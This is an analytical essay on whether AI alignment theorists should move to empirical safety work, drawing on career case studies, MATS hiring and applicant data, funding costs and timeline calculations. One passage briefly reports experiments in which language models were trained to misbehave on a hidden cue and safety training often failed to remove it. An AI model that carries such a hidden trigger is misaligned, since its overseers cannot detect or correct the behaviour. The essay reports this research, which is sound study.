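Gillen describes himself in his forum profile (*Jeremy Gillen*) as an alignment researcher who works mostly on things that are "vaguely agent foundations". Larsen left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and then became a researcher at the AI Futures Project (MATS, *Thomas Larsen*).

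In a testimonial for MATS that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Larsen wrote that without the program he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is part of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, so his alternative to a mentored training program was even more abstract theory. MATS chose the testimonial and Larsen was praising the program, but he had no obvious reason to invent that alternative.

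One of these three moved to experiments, one stayed in theory and one left research for policy. The team also included Hebbar, Barnett and Lucassen, and depending on what they did, the share of the six who moved to experiments could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

### People who can do both

Several of the best-known alignment researchers have worked on both theory and experiments. Paul Christiano trained in theoretical computer science and helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback at OpenAI. He then chose to leave experiments for theory and founded ARC, though he seems to have been able to do good work of either kind. His next move, according to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, was to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

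Evan Hubinger moved the other way, from theory to experiments. At MIRI he worked on how training might produce a deceptive AI, which was then a theoretical concern. At Anthropic he led experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave badly when given a hidden cue and found that safety training often failed to remove the behavior. His methods changed much more than his subject did, and he arrived with a clear idea of what to test. Alex Turner changed both his subject and his methods. His doctoral work included theorems about why many goals would lead an ideal agent to seek power, and he later ran experiments that steer a language model by adding to its internal activity.

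These cases show that some theorists can do empirical work, but people are more likely to hear about the successes than the failures. Suppose 20 theorists try to become experimenters, and five do well while 15 give up within two years. Someone who thinks of successful examples will remember the five, and the move will look easier than it is. Those five are also more likely to have been good programmers already, or to have joined a company that gave them engineers and computing power.

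Failed moves back into theory are just as hard to see, because an experimenter who spends six months on agent foundations without making progress may return to her old work with nothing to publish. Kwa's account is unusual because he described a failure soon after it happened.

People also move from experiments to governance. Aaron Scher graduated in psychology in 2022, did alignment research through MATS and managed student teams that worked on interpretability and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users). He now studies how countries could verify an international agreement on AI, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. Larsen also moved to policy, but from theory. Critics who count only the researchers who leave experiments for theory will overlook those who leave for policy, who may be more numerous.

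### Teams that changed direction together

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its research focus while staying at the company. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose safety problems where their skills give them an advantage and measure progress on concrete tasks. Progress on full reverse-engineering had disappointed them, and newer models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly. They also thought that interpretability skills and tools carried over well to problems outside the field's traditional scope.

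Charbel-Raphaël had urged something similar two years earlier, so his critics could say the field corrected itself, though slowly. In the discussion, one longtime skeptic thanked Nanda for writing about the change because "most people pivot quietly". The skeptic thought the disappointment had been foreseeable and blamed the community's habit of deferring to a few admired researchers. Many readers disagreed. One replied that a few people do have far more influence than others and that the field should keep appreciating them. Other interpretability researchers still think full understanding is worth pursuing.

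This was a small pivot in the previous section's terms, and the team could make it fairly easily because its members kept their colleagues, computing power and knowledge of language models. A logician who joined them would have to acquire most of these. The team's experience supports moving people from ambitious to practical work on real networks, which might apply to Timaeus or Simplex, but it offers little evidence about CORAL or Orthogonal.

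Whole groups have also moved towards speculative research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus had formed Sequent, a nonprofit that aims to develop methods that give higher confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. It plans to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. The researchers already worked on alignment, some of them on theory, so they may have changed employer more than subject, though critics could count their move as a loss to a major government institute.

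Geoffrey Irving's career shows how often a senior researcher can change roles. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that when he left DeepMind for the institute, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He enjoyed working across many areas there, and he now plans to concentrate on alignment. He expects to work on a portfolio of bets, none of them "all that likely to work". He chose this after several years away from technical alignment, even though he had been close to the institute's testing of current systems and could have stayed with it.

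A research program can also become more empirical as it matures. Kwa compared his team with researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who had studied how to infer people's goals from their behavior. They too began with a puzzle: theorems showed that the inference was impossible in general, yet people do it all the time. Kwa had heard from a colleague that they moved fairly quickly from conceptual work to computer science theory and experiments. His own team never got that far. He guessed that the Berkeley problem was easier, and he didn't think that line of research had led anywhere.

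### Recruits from other sciences

Defenders say speculative programs bring in people whom empirical safety teams would never have hired. PIBBSS, a borderline group in the broad count, tries to do this with a summer fellowship. It reported that its 2024 fellowship helped several early- and mid-career researchers move into AI safety. The fellows were more senior than previous fellows and produced more complete work, including what one mentor called "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability).

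That mentor's praise is modest, so it supports the defenders' case better than extravagant praise would. It suggests that an outsider can, with help, do respectable work on real networks after a summer's fellowship. It also makes it harder to argue that PIBBSS competes with empirical work, since a fellow who writes an interpretability paper but would otherwise have stayed in another science adds to that work. However, these claims come from the program itself, and "several" researchers could mean three or ten.

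Ari Brill is one such recruit. The forum profile *Ari Brill* describes a move from astrophysics to a research post at PIBBSS, building mathematical and empirical models of how AI systems form internal representations of the world. One of the projects uses physics to pursue an ambitious kind of interpretability. A career summary can't show what Brill would have done otherwise. If Brill would have remained an astrophysicist, m is 0 in this case and the program took nothing from safety experiments. If Brill was already determined to work on AI safety and would have joined an empirical team, PIBBSS gets less credit.

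Other funders recruit in similar ways, including ARIA, through its Safeguarded AI program, and the UK AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project offers grants to researchers in a wide range of disciplines. Adam Shimi's Refine, a small incubator that began in 2022, looked for people with unusual approaches to alignment. A grant to a university mathematician probably draws little effort away from safety experiments while she keeps her post, because without it she would mostly have done other mathematics. An incubator that recruits people who have already decided to work on alignment could draw away more. For all of these programs, the effect on urgent safety work depends much less on the size of the grants than on what the recipients were doing a year earlier and what they do two years later.

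One former MIRI researcher recalled that he and a colleague had each come from an unrelated position, such as a software job or graduate school, and had first worked on the subject in their spare time. This supports the claim that early theorists weren't taken from empirical safety work, but hardly any such work existed when people like Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI in 2017. Anyone with the same interests today would find hundreds of people testing language models, several training programs and much better pay. The share of theorists who would otherwise do empirical safety work is therefore probably higher among new theorists than in the earlier generation, which critics and defenders know best.

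### Why newcomers are the easiest to move

People who have not yet specialized have little to lose by choosing experimental work. A 23-year-old deciding between Demski's stream at MATS and an interpretability stream needs a few months of training in either case, and has no reputation, contacts or unpublished ideas tying her to one of them. She may have no settled view of AI, so her first mentor's opinions can determine which problems she thinks are important. As Xiang and colleagues found with doctoral students, someone who changes subject this early loses little besides time.

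The earlier worked example gave a loss of 0.1 researcher-years for each theorist. For a newcomer who already wants to work on AI safety, 0.7 might be a better guess for m than 0.4, and after training she may be 0.9 as productive as other experimenters instead of half as productive. With a still at 0.5:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.32 researcher-years

These values are also made up, but they show why the objection to recruiting a newcomer is about three times as strong as the objection to keeping an established theorist. With these values, a year of the newcomer's theory would have to do almost a third as much good as a year of empirical work. Whether a is as high as 0.5 depends on how many places there are for beginners.

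AFFINE is the clearest example of a program that tries to draw newcomers towards theory. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar for 30 people, most with a background in science or engineering and some with little knowledge of alignment. The organizers wanted them to think about the whole problem without worrying about producing results. AFFINE says this was hard at first because the participants kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers solved this by telling them outright that they were there for ambitious theory and "not for anything empirical".

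Thirty people for one month adds up to 2.5 researcher-years, before any of the discounts. That is a small loss even if every participant would otherwise have been running experiments. Career changes would matter much more. If five of them became theorists because of the seminar, empirical work would lose about 1.6 researcher-years every year for as long as they remained theorists. AFFINE is also planning another seminar and a longer fellowship.

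The organizers report that participants rated the seminar 8.6 out of 10 for how much it had changed their picture of the alignment problem. If that is accurate, critics have some reason to worry. But people who have just enjoyed a month together often overestimate its effect, and the survey took place only a month after the seminar. Some participants never intended to do research. They worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication, and said the seminar was more useful to them than events on governance. The organizers first saw their presence as a flaw but now plan to invite more people like them.

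Other signs suggest that theory is still attracting people without MIRI. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. A local student who doubted they had anything to contribute was encouraged to apply. The planned attendance was more than twice the narrow headcount of 14, so either that count misses many part-time and independent theorists, or the conference draws heavily on people who are only curious, or probably both.

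Someone who is unsure whether she can do theory also has no quick way to find out. The same former MIRI researcher had suggested to perhaps ten people that they get a job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if they made progress. He didn't know if this had worked for any of them. He worried that those who took jobs in technical safety would adopt their employers' opinions and lose the motivation to think independently, though he called this speculation. An alternative is to pay newcomers to investigate for one to four years, which is expensive and, if the critics are right, uses up the years when they could most easily have learned to run experiments.

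### The drift towards tractable problems

John Wentworth thinks newcomers are already moving away from hard problems without any encouragement from critics. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he gives the example of Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors have been fooled. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob spends the same time working on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him.

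This can happen without Bob or his funders being foolish. They can see that he is making progress on something, but it's very hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose 100 newcomers start out evenly divided between hard and tractable problems. If half of those working on hard problems leave each year, and a tenth of those working on tractable ones, about 6 of the first group and 36 of the second will be left after three years. It would then look as if researchers had judged tractable work to be about six times as important, although nobody had compared the two.

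Wentworth adds a third researcher, Carol, who gives up on the hard problem before she has properly started. She notices that tampered sensors would undermine every method that relies on accurate feedback. She wonders how to do without such feedback, can't see where to begin, and finds a reason to do something easier. She might assume the difficulty away, or tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI, which can solve the harder problem later. Wentworth thinks the most common response is not to consider whether solving the easier problem would help, because everyone around her treats it as useful.

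Wentworth also thinks that AI companies reinforce the drift. In his hypothetical story, which has thinly disguised characters, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI prefers the adviser whose view of alignment is compatible with racing, and that view becomes the company's official one. If he is right, a newcomer will find more jobs in research that companies can do while they keep building larger models, whether or not that research is valuable.

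The model closely fits what happened to Kwa. He could find few concrete problems, went part-time, and moved to an area where he could tell whether his work was succeeding. AFFINE's organizers describe the same pressure, saying that status, funding and training programs that last only months all favor people who can show results. MIRI's retreat may have added to this pressure. One theorist thought that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach like agent foundations must be doomed.

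But Wentworth's division between hard and tractable problems doesn't match the division between theory and empirical safety work. He says explicitly that people other than theorists also make progress on hard problems. In his own example, Alice's next job is in governance rather than experimental work. One of Kwa's interviewers feared a worse outcome, in which people who lose hope in alignment theory move into machine-learning research that mainly makes AI more capable. Some of those who leave theory will end up running safety experiments, as Kwa did, but the model gives no estimate of how many.

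The drift limits how much a speculative program can take from experiments. Suppose a program recruits five newcomers a year, and each reduces empirical work by 0.32 researcher-years for every year they stay. If nobody ever left, the program would have 50 people in its tenth year, and the loss that year would be 16 researcher-years. If half its members leave each year, it levels off at about ten people and an annual loss of 3.2 researcher-years. A critic who believes Wentworth's account should therefore worry less about newcomers who try theory, because most will soon move on, and more about the few who stay.

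Wentworth thinks who stays depends on ability. He faults the field for relying on student clubs, which mostly supply ordinary science undergraduates, because he thinks people need roughly the skills of a physics postdoc to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community largely separate from the current field. This would reduce competition for the undergraduates whom training programs now teach to run experiments, but increase it for people like Brill, whom interpretability teams might also want.

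Demski and Eisenstat stayed, which is consistent with Wentworth's explanation. It is equally consistent with the pivot penalty, since after years in agent foundations they had far more to lose by leaving than Kwa did after one year. Wentworth also has a stake in the answer, since he works on natural abstractions.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these cases has a comparison group. Two of MIRI's former theorists are known to have stayed in theory, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often experimenters who lose their jobs stay in experimental work. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which broke up at almost the same time, is a possible comparison. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which it had set up the year before to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said that it had struggled to get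 the computing power it needed. Tracking every member of both teams for two years would show whether theorists are less likely than other safety researchers to switch to other kinds of work, or whether most specialists look for work similar to their last job.

Newcomers would be better to study because there are more of them and programs have to turn some away. A training program could list the applicants who narrowly won or missed a place in a theory stream, then record what each was doing one, three and five years later. If those who missed out mostly joined empirical teams, m would be high. If they went to graduate school in mathematics or took software jobs, it would be low. The records would have to separate theory, experiments, governance and capabilities work, because a single figure for alumni "working in AI safety" would put Kwa, Gillen and Larsen in the same category. They would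 also have to include people who tried a new area and went back, because those people seldom write about it.

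## Jobs, mentors and money in empirical safety work

A theorist who decides to run safety experiments still has to find a team that can use her. Absorption is the ability of existing teams to turn new people into additional useful work. It largely determines *a*, the share of her output that is additional. It also affects *s*, her output relative to an established researcher's, because colleagues have to spend time teaching her.

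### From a vacancy to extra research

The researcher first needs a vacancy, which requires someone with the money for a salary and permission to spend it. The team must then prefer hiring her to hiring another applicant or leaving the post empty.

Once she arrives, a senior colleague has to help her choose projects and check her work. Suppose her own research is worth 0.6 of an established researcher's, and she takes up four hours a week of a colleague who is twice as productive as average. That is a tenth of the colleague's time, or 0.2 researcher-years, so s is only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

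A new researcher also needs computing time. If a team has enough for ten experiments a month and already has ideas for fifteen, another person with ideas adds little unless those ideas are better. Even a team at a rich company can run short of computing time, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

The last step is to ask what would have happened to the post without her:

**a = u + (1 − u) × (1 − r)**

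Here u is the chance that the post would have stayed empty, and r is the next applicant's output as a share of hers. If u is 0.2 and the next applicant would produce 90% as much, a is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the next applicant is just as good, a equals u. The formula assumes that the applicant who isn't hired leaves the field. If that applicant instead takes a safety job that nobody else would have filled, the field keeps both people and a is 1.

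### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS, the training program for new safety researchers, interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and other prominent people in the field. It promised them anonymity and published a consensus view, so readers can't tell how many people held each opinion. MATS sorted researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner.
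- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Neel Nanda is one of its examples.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research well enough to contribute, but are most useful for managing people and projects or communicating the work.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
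| Technical organizations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies' safety teams had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. Most of the work a good experimenter does on such a team would otherwise have to wait. The companies also required very strong programming skills, because a weak programmer can get lost in their enormous codebases.

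Few employers wanted Connectors. A small organization typically forms around one Connector's idea and then hires people to test it, so a second person with a different idea is not much help. Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record. Academics valued Connectors more than companies or small organizations did. MATS noticed many inexperienced would-be Connectors applying to training programs and suspected that the field was attracting too many of them.

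This makes it harder to move theorists into empirical teams. MATS described most Connectors as able to design and run experiments, which specialists in agent foundations often can't do. Such a specialist would have to become an Iterator, the type her current work prepares her for least. MATS thought that even people hired as Iterators from outside the field, who could already program or do research well, could need six months or more of extra training.

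Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI theorist, objected that MATS was treating what employers wanted as what the field needed. MATS replied that it was describing the jobs and grants that existed, not those that ought to exist, and it changed the report's title. It added that it saw few openings for theoretical research outside the current approach to AI. The interviews are therefore good evidence about whether a theorist could have found an empirical job in 2024, but they can't show which kind of research was more valuable.

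### The queue for places

In *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS reports that 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 program. Of these, 189 were each ranked by at least one research group as someone it might take. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. A theorist who took one of those places would probably have displaced someone a mentor also wanted.

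MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, described the same problem when the program was accepting about 15% of applicants. Many of the people it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers, some with safety experience, who couldn't find anything better. In summer 2026 only 5.7% of applicants received an offer.

The queue extends well beyond MATS. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships this year. *AI safety undervalues founders* estimates that the number of working researchers in the field grows by about 25% a year, which would add 150 posts to a field of 600. That leaves more than a dozen graduates for each new post, though some will replace people who leave, and others will return to a degree or an old job. If all 34 people in the broad count joined the queue, they would lengthen it by less than 2%.

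The MATS figures also show that some newcomers are open to both theoretical and empirical work. Applicants could choose several tracks, and of the 2,203 applicants, 687 chose theory and 1,683 chose empirical research. Only 520 didn't choose empirical research, so at least 167 of those who chose theory also chose empirical research. Among people who received offers, at least 17 of the 36 who chose theory had done the same. This supports the critics' view that a newcomer's choice of theory is often not fixed. But choosing an extra track takes little effort, and it doesn't show that someone would be good at the work.

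### A bar that counts against theorists

To choose applicants for the empirical track, MATS combines three scores:

**Total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills**

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, which is 7% of the total score. MATS also multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is in a neighboring area and 0.60 if it is distant.

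A hypothetical theorist who scores 9 out of 10 for research, 3 for machine learning, 4 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills gets a total of 5.4 after the discount for distant experience. A recent machine-learning graduate who scores 6 for research, 7 for machine learning, 7 for software, 6 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills gets 6.4. Without the discount, the theorist would get 7.2, well above the graduate's total.

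The discount may be fair. It is milder than the 0.45 that the pivot research suggested for a very large change of subject, though it measures something different. But a selection process like this would reject some theorists who would do well after a year of practice.

It isn't clear how well any such score identifies good researchers. MATS (2026) compared application data with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, a timed coding test predicted who would be admitted but had almost no relationship with those ratings. All the application data combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings cover only people MATS admitted, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have done, and the test may still have kept out people who would have struggled. Even so, both critics and defenders should be modest about predicting which theorists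 could run experiments.

### Too few people to supervise

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. Teams had become extremely selective because nobody had time to support a person who needed a lot of help. When hiring, they relied most on the word of a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate. A few large organizations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get their internal rules on staff numbers changed.

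Public job listings fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists 69 openings at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The count leaves out the large AI companies and jobs filled privately. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they most lacked people who could lead work independently and contribute immediately.

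MATS's own recruitment of mentors looks healthier. Its *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, with the mentors chosen from 115 applicants, and its *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *AI safety undervalues founders* also reports that mentor applications to MATS are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with 1.8 for fellow applications. But a fellow can expect as little as one hour a week with a mentor for about three months, while an employee needs year-round supervision from someone who is also responsible for the results. Plenty of researchers seem willing to mentor fellows, so the shortage is probably of people who can supervise employees.

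An established theorist has the advantage of already working independently and being known in the field. She might also be more useful as a manager than as an experimenter, since managing research well doesn't require being a great researcher. If she supervised four beginners whom the team couldn't otherwise have hired, and each added 0.4 researcher-years, she would add 1.6 researcher-years, far more than the 0.25 in the earlier example. But a person who has spent ten years on proofs may not be able to tell a beginner why a training run failed, and few people from small theory groups have managed a team.

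### Jobs at laboratories and institutes

There are several times as many advertised research jobs as theorists. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek analyzed three years of safety and security openings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. At the AI companies, 239 of the 645 listings called for research skills, as did 117 of the 215 at the UK's AI Security Institute. That is nearly 120 research openings a year, though some were for policy research, and a listing may cover several jobs or repeat an old one.

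The companies asked for information security in 49% of listings and research in 37%, and a logician won't meet the need for security. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 also distinguished jobs testing new safety ideas from jobs building them into products. Companies mostly fill the product jobs from their existing engineering staff, so outsiders compete for the smaller number of research jobs.

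Fellowships are another route into empirical safety work. Between 25% and 50% of earlier Anthropic fellows reportedly received job offers (Business Today, 2026). The heads of organizations who answered 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) also recommended courses and fellowships, including MATS, for building skills. A theorist who followed this advice would compete with the same graduates for these places.

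Employers receive hundreds of applications and still leave some posts empty for months. One organization had 670 applicants for a single non-research post. Some managers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. A theorist who meets their standard may therefore fill a job that would have stayed empty, but one who falls just short adds nothing by applying.

For that reason, an average value of *a* is misleading. Suppose ten theorists look for empirical jobs. If *s* and *a* are both 0.5, the field gains 2.5 researcher-years. If only two of them qualify, and for those two *s* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.8, it gains about 1.1. Critics who want to move people should concentrate on those two, because the other eight would lose their theory jobs without adding any empirical work.

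Employers' preferences may also be changing. MATS still found the strongest demand for Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organizations it interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. That is a prediction, and nobody has checked how well employers' 2024 predictions turned out. One of the people who worked on the interviews later said that companies were starting to look for a mixture of the two types.

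### Is empirical work short of money?

In 2023, David Manheim claimed that work on language models was not very short of funding. That still seems broadly right in 2026, at least for established lines of research. Foundations give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety as a whole, and the AI companies pay for their own safety teams. For its winter 2027 program, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. If it takes 120 people again, stipends and computing alone will cost $5.2 million. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 complained more about a lack of supervisors than a lack of money.

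But the money doesn't reach everyone. In 2024 MATS found that organizations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funds. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and said they are so busy that they pass up promising opportunities. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which avoids some kinds of project altogether. An experimenter at a new nonprofit may therefore have trouble raising $200,000 even though the field as a whole has plenty of money. Hiring more grantmakers might help her more than closing a theory program would.

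### Why the funder's cost can be higher than the researcher's

A funder could give a theorist's salary to an experimenter even if the theorist would never run experiments herself. How much empirical work that would buy depends on the cost of each researcher, and an experimenter also needs computing power, which can cost about as much as her salary. Almeida (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* that Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and gives each about $15,000 of computing a month. The table extends those rates to a full year and assumes that a theorist would receive the same stipend but need no computing.

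| | Anthropic fellowship, for a full year | MATS fellowship, for one program |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $200,200 | $19,200 |
| Computing | $180,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of an experimenter | $380,200 | $43,200 |
| Cost of a theorist | $200,200 | $19,200 |
| Experimenters for the price of one theorist | 0.53 | 0.44 |

So a funder who gives up one theorist can afford about half an experimenter. This ratio leaves out management, offices and housing, which cost about the same for both. If MATS spent $20,000 per person on those, a theorist would cost 62% as much as an experimenter, up from 44%. Both programs are also for people early in their careers. A senior experimenter at an AI company costs far more, so a theorist's grant would cover a much smaller fraction of that cost.

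The funder's break-even condition resembles the one for moving people:

**v > c × d × a**

As before, v is the value of a year of theory, measured in years of established empirical research. The theorist costs c times as much as the experimenter, and d is the chance that the money would otherwise go to empirical safety work. Here a is the share of the funded experiments that would not have happened without the money. The formula assumes that the money pays for someone as productive as an established researcher.

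With c at 0.53, d at 1 and a at 0.5, the break-even point is 0.26, more than twice the 0.1 in the original example about moving people. If a funder stopped paying 34 theorists at Anthropic's rate, it would free $6.8 million a year, enough for about 18 experimenters. If half of their work were additional, the field would gain 9 researcher-years, or 1.6% of empirical staff, compared with 3.4 researcher-years from the theorists' own moves.

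The argument about money is stronger for critics than the one about people. It holds even if no theorist is good at experiments, as long as at least one willing experimenter lacks a salary. There surely is one, given how many capable people the fellowships turn away.

Critics can count both gains when a theorist takes an empirical job that already has funding, because the field gets her work and her old salary can pay for someone else. If her old salary funds the new job, the field gets only one new experimenter.

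One weak point in the argument is that money, though easier to redirect than people, can't always be redirected. If a theory program closes, a donor who loves mathematics may give to a university instead. For such a donor, d might be 0.3, which lowers the break-even point to 0.08. For a foundation that funds every kind of safety research from one budget, d is close to 1.

The shortage of supervisors also limits what the money can buy. A team with nobody free to train another beginner can't use a second stipend. If *a* falls to 0.2, the break-even point is 0.11, even for a foundation with *d* at 1. A funder could pay for supervisors first, but employers say they can't find people who can supervise.

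### Established directions or independent attempts

The 2024 interviews suggest that many funders had already sided with the critics. Funders of independent research told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer new speculative agendas. MATS didn't explain why. One likely reason is time, since a busy grantmaker can compare ten interpretability proposals with each other but has to judge a new mathematical theory from scratch. A researcher may therefore struggle to get funding for an unusual idea even if it is good.

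Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, argued that funders should put far more into able newcomers who want to work independently on the core problems of alignment, even if that means taking a lot of money away from existing empirical research. He had in mind a young person who gets a year's salary to think about the problem from the beginning, followed by a review, with funding for up to three years. Like Wentworth, he thought researchers mostly studied what was easy to study.

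He also had an explanation for the lack of such people. Funders rely on the opinions of people they trust, who form them through many small conversations in which established work sounds important. Newcomers see no money for independent thinking and don't try it, so funders see few good candidates and conclude that there is no demand. That 687 people chose theory when applying to MATS in 2026 suggests that lack of interest is not the main obstacle, though most of them probably had mentored research in mind rather than three years of working alone.

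Kidd replied in the same discussion that, even with a much larger budget, he wasn't sure no-questions-asked stipends would suit people without mentors, useful feedback or research support. He suggested doctoral programs, which can give students several years of funding and considerable freedom. Benson-Tilsen doubted this would work. He knew about a dozen professors on one list of possible supervisors and guessed that one or two would really support such open-ended research. He feared the others would steer students towards papers their colleagues would recognize.

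A third participant, who was more hopeful about empirical work, said he would support independent newcomers if resources were unlimited, but was unsure given current resources. At a break-even point of 0.26, supporting ten such newcomers for three years would take about eight researcher-years away from empirical work. Benson-Tilsen would consider that well worthwhile, because he expects most existing research to contribute nothing to the core problems. Someone who expects useful discoveries to come from running simple experiments and following up surprises would rather keep those eight years for empirical work.

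Kidd said in 2024 that agent foundations was especially short of good mentors, and the beginners on MIRI's theory team struggled even with regular advice from Nate Soares. Letting newcomers work without mentors avoids the shortage but gives them less help than that team had. By 2026 MATS was offering mentored places in theory, including with ARC, whose fellows often get two or three hours a week with their mentor, time the mentor could have spent on theory.

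## How timelines and AI research labor change the calculation

The value of moving a theorist into experiments depends on how soon AI systems will be capable enough for an alignment failure to be catastrophic. A program that needs fifteen years is worth little if only five remain. But retraining also takes up a larger share of a shorter period, leaving the theorist less time to do useful work.

Suppose a theorist spends a year learning to run experiments, produces nothing during that year, and then works as well as an established empirical researcher. As in the earlier examples, half of her output is additional.

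| Years remaining | Years of experiments after retraining | Additional researcher-years | Break-even value of a year of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 14 | 7 | 0.47 |

The break-even value here is the additional work divided by the years remaining.

When timelines are short, the time it takes to retrain a theory researcher is a stronger reason to leave her where she is, since the break-even value of theory work at two years is about half what it is at fifteen. But short timelines also make theory less valuable. If they cut its value by more than half, the case for moving her gets stronger overall. The critic in the 2025 forum debate guessed that they cut it by a factor of ten, and a program that is useless until finished would lose all its value if it couldn't be finished in time.

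Nobody knows how many years remain. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years but could take ten or more. If the three periods in the table are equally likely, moving the theorist adds 3.2 researcher-years on average. Her theory can help only if fifteen years remain. If it then has a 1% chance of success, success must be worth 950 researcher-years to match that gain. If fifteen years were certain, it would have to be worth 700.

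A two-thirds chance of running out of time raises the bar by only about a third, because she would also complete few experiments in the shorter periods. A critic could answer that experiments matter more when danger is close. If they are worth three times as much when two years remain, the bar rises to 1,050.

### Handing unfinished theory to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov disputes this calculation's assumption that unfinished theory is worthless. He expects that AI will eventually do some alignment research and that people will have to tell it what to work on. They can direct it towards a line of research only if someone has already developed that line far enough to describe it. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

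On Nesov's view, people can usefully start a program that they could not finish for decades, even if they are sure that timelines are short. He thinks the argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

One commenter objected that AI agents will pursue a program only if whoever directs them thinks it is worthwhile. If the leaders of AI companies consider agent foundations a dead end, their agents won't work on it and the groundwork will be wasted. The commenter concluded that theorists should try to make their programs credible to those leaders, prepare to supervise AI agents, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap.

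Another participant thought company leaders would matter much less than this, because several companies compete and none stays far ahead for long. As long as one of them sells access to its best models, a theorist can direct them herself. The commenter replied that companies also control most of the computing power and would keep more of it for their own research once AI could automate that research. Someone else suggested that companies might stop selling their strongest models, for example if they became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress had also sped up, a model three months behind the best could be far less capable.

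Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an initiative that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution (formerly Sequent), plans to spend heavily on AI labor for theoretical alignment research, including agent foundations. Resolution doesn't need an AI company to approve of its research, but it does need to buy access to models from one.

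The value of early theory work depends heavily on the program's credibility, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI would eventually do 1,000 researcher-years of work on a theory program if directed to it, and two years of groundwork by one theorist would make that labor 1% more productive. Her groundwork would then add the equivalent of 10 researcher-years. If there is a 50% chance that trustworthy AI labor arrives in time and a 20% chance that someone with enough computing power chooses her program, the expected gain is 1 researcher-year, compared with 0.5 if she retrained with two years left. If the chance that anyone chooses her program is only 2%, the expected gain falls to 0.1, and retraining would be the better choice.

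This calculation favors theory because it counts a year of AI theory as equal to a year of human experiments. The critic in the forum debate also worried that flawed groundwork could entrench bad ideas in future AI research. He or she suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument because it gave them a reason to carry on as before.

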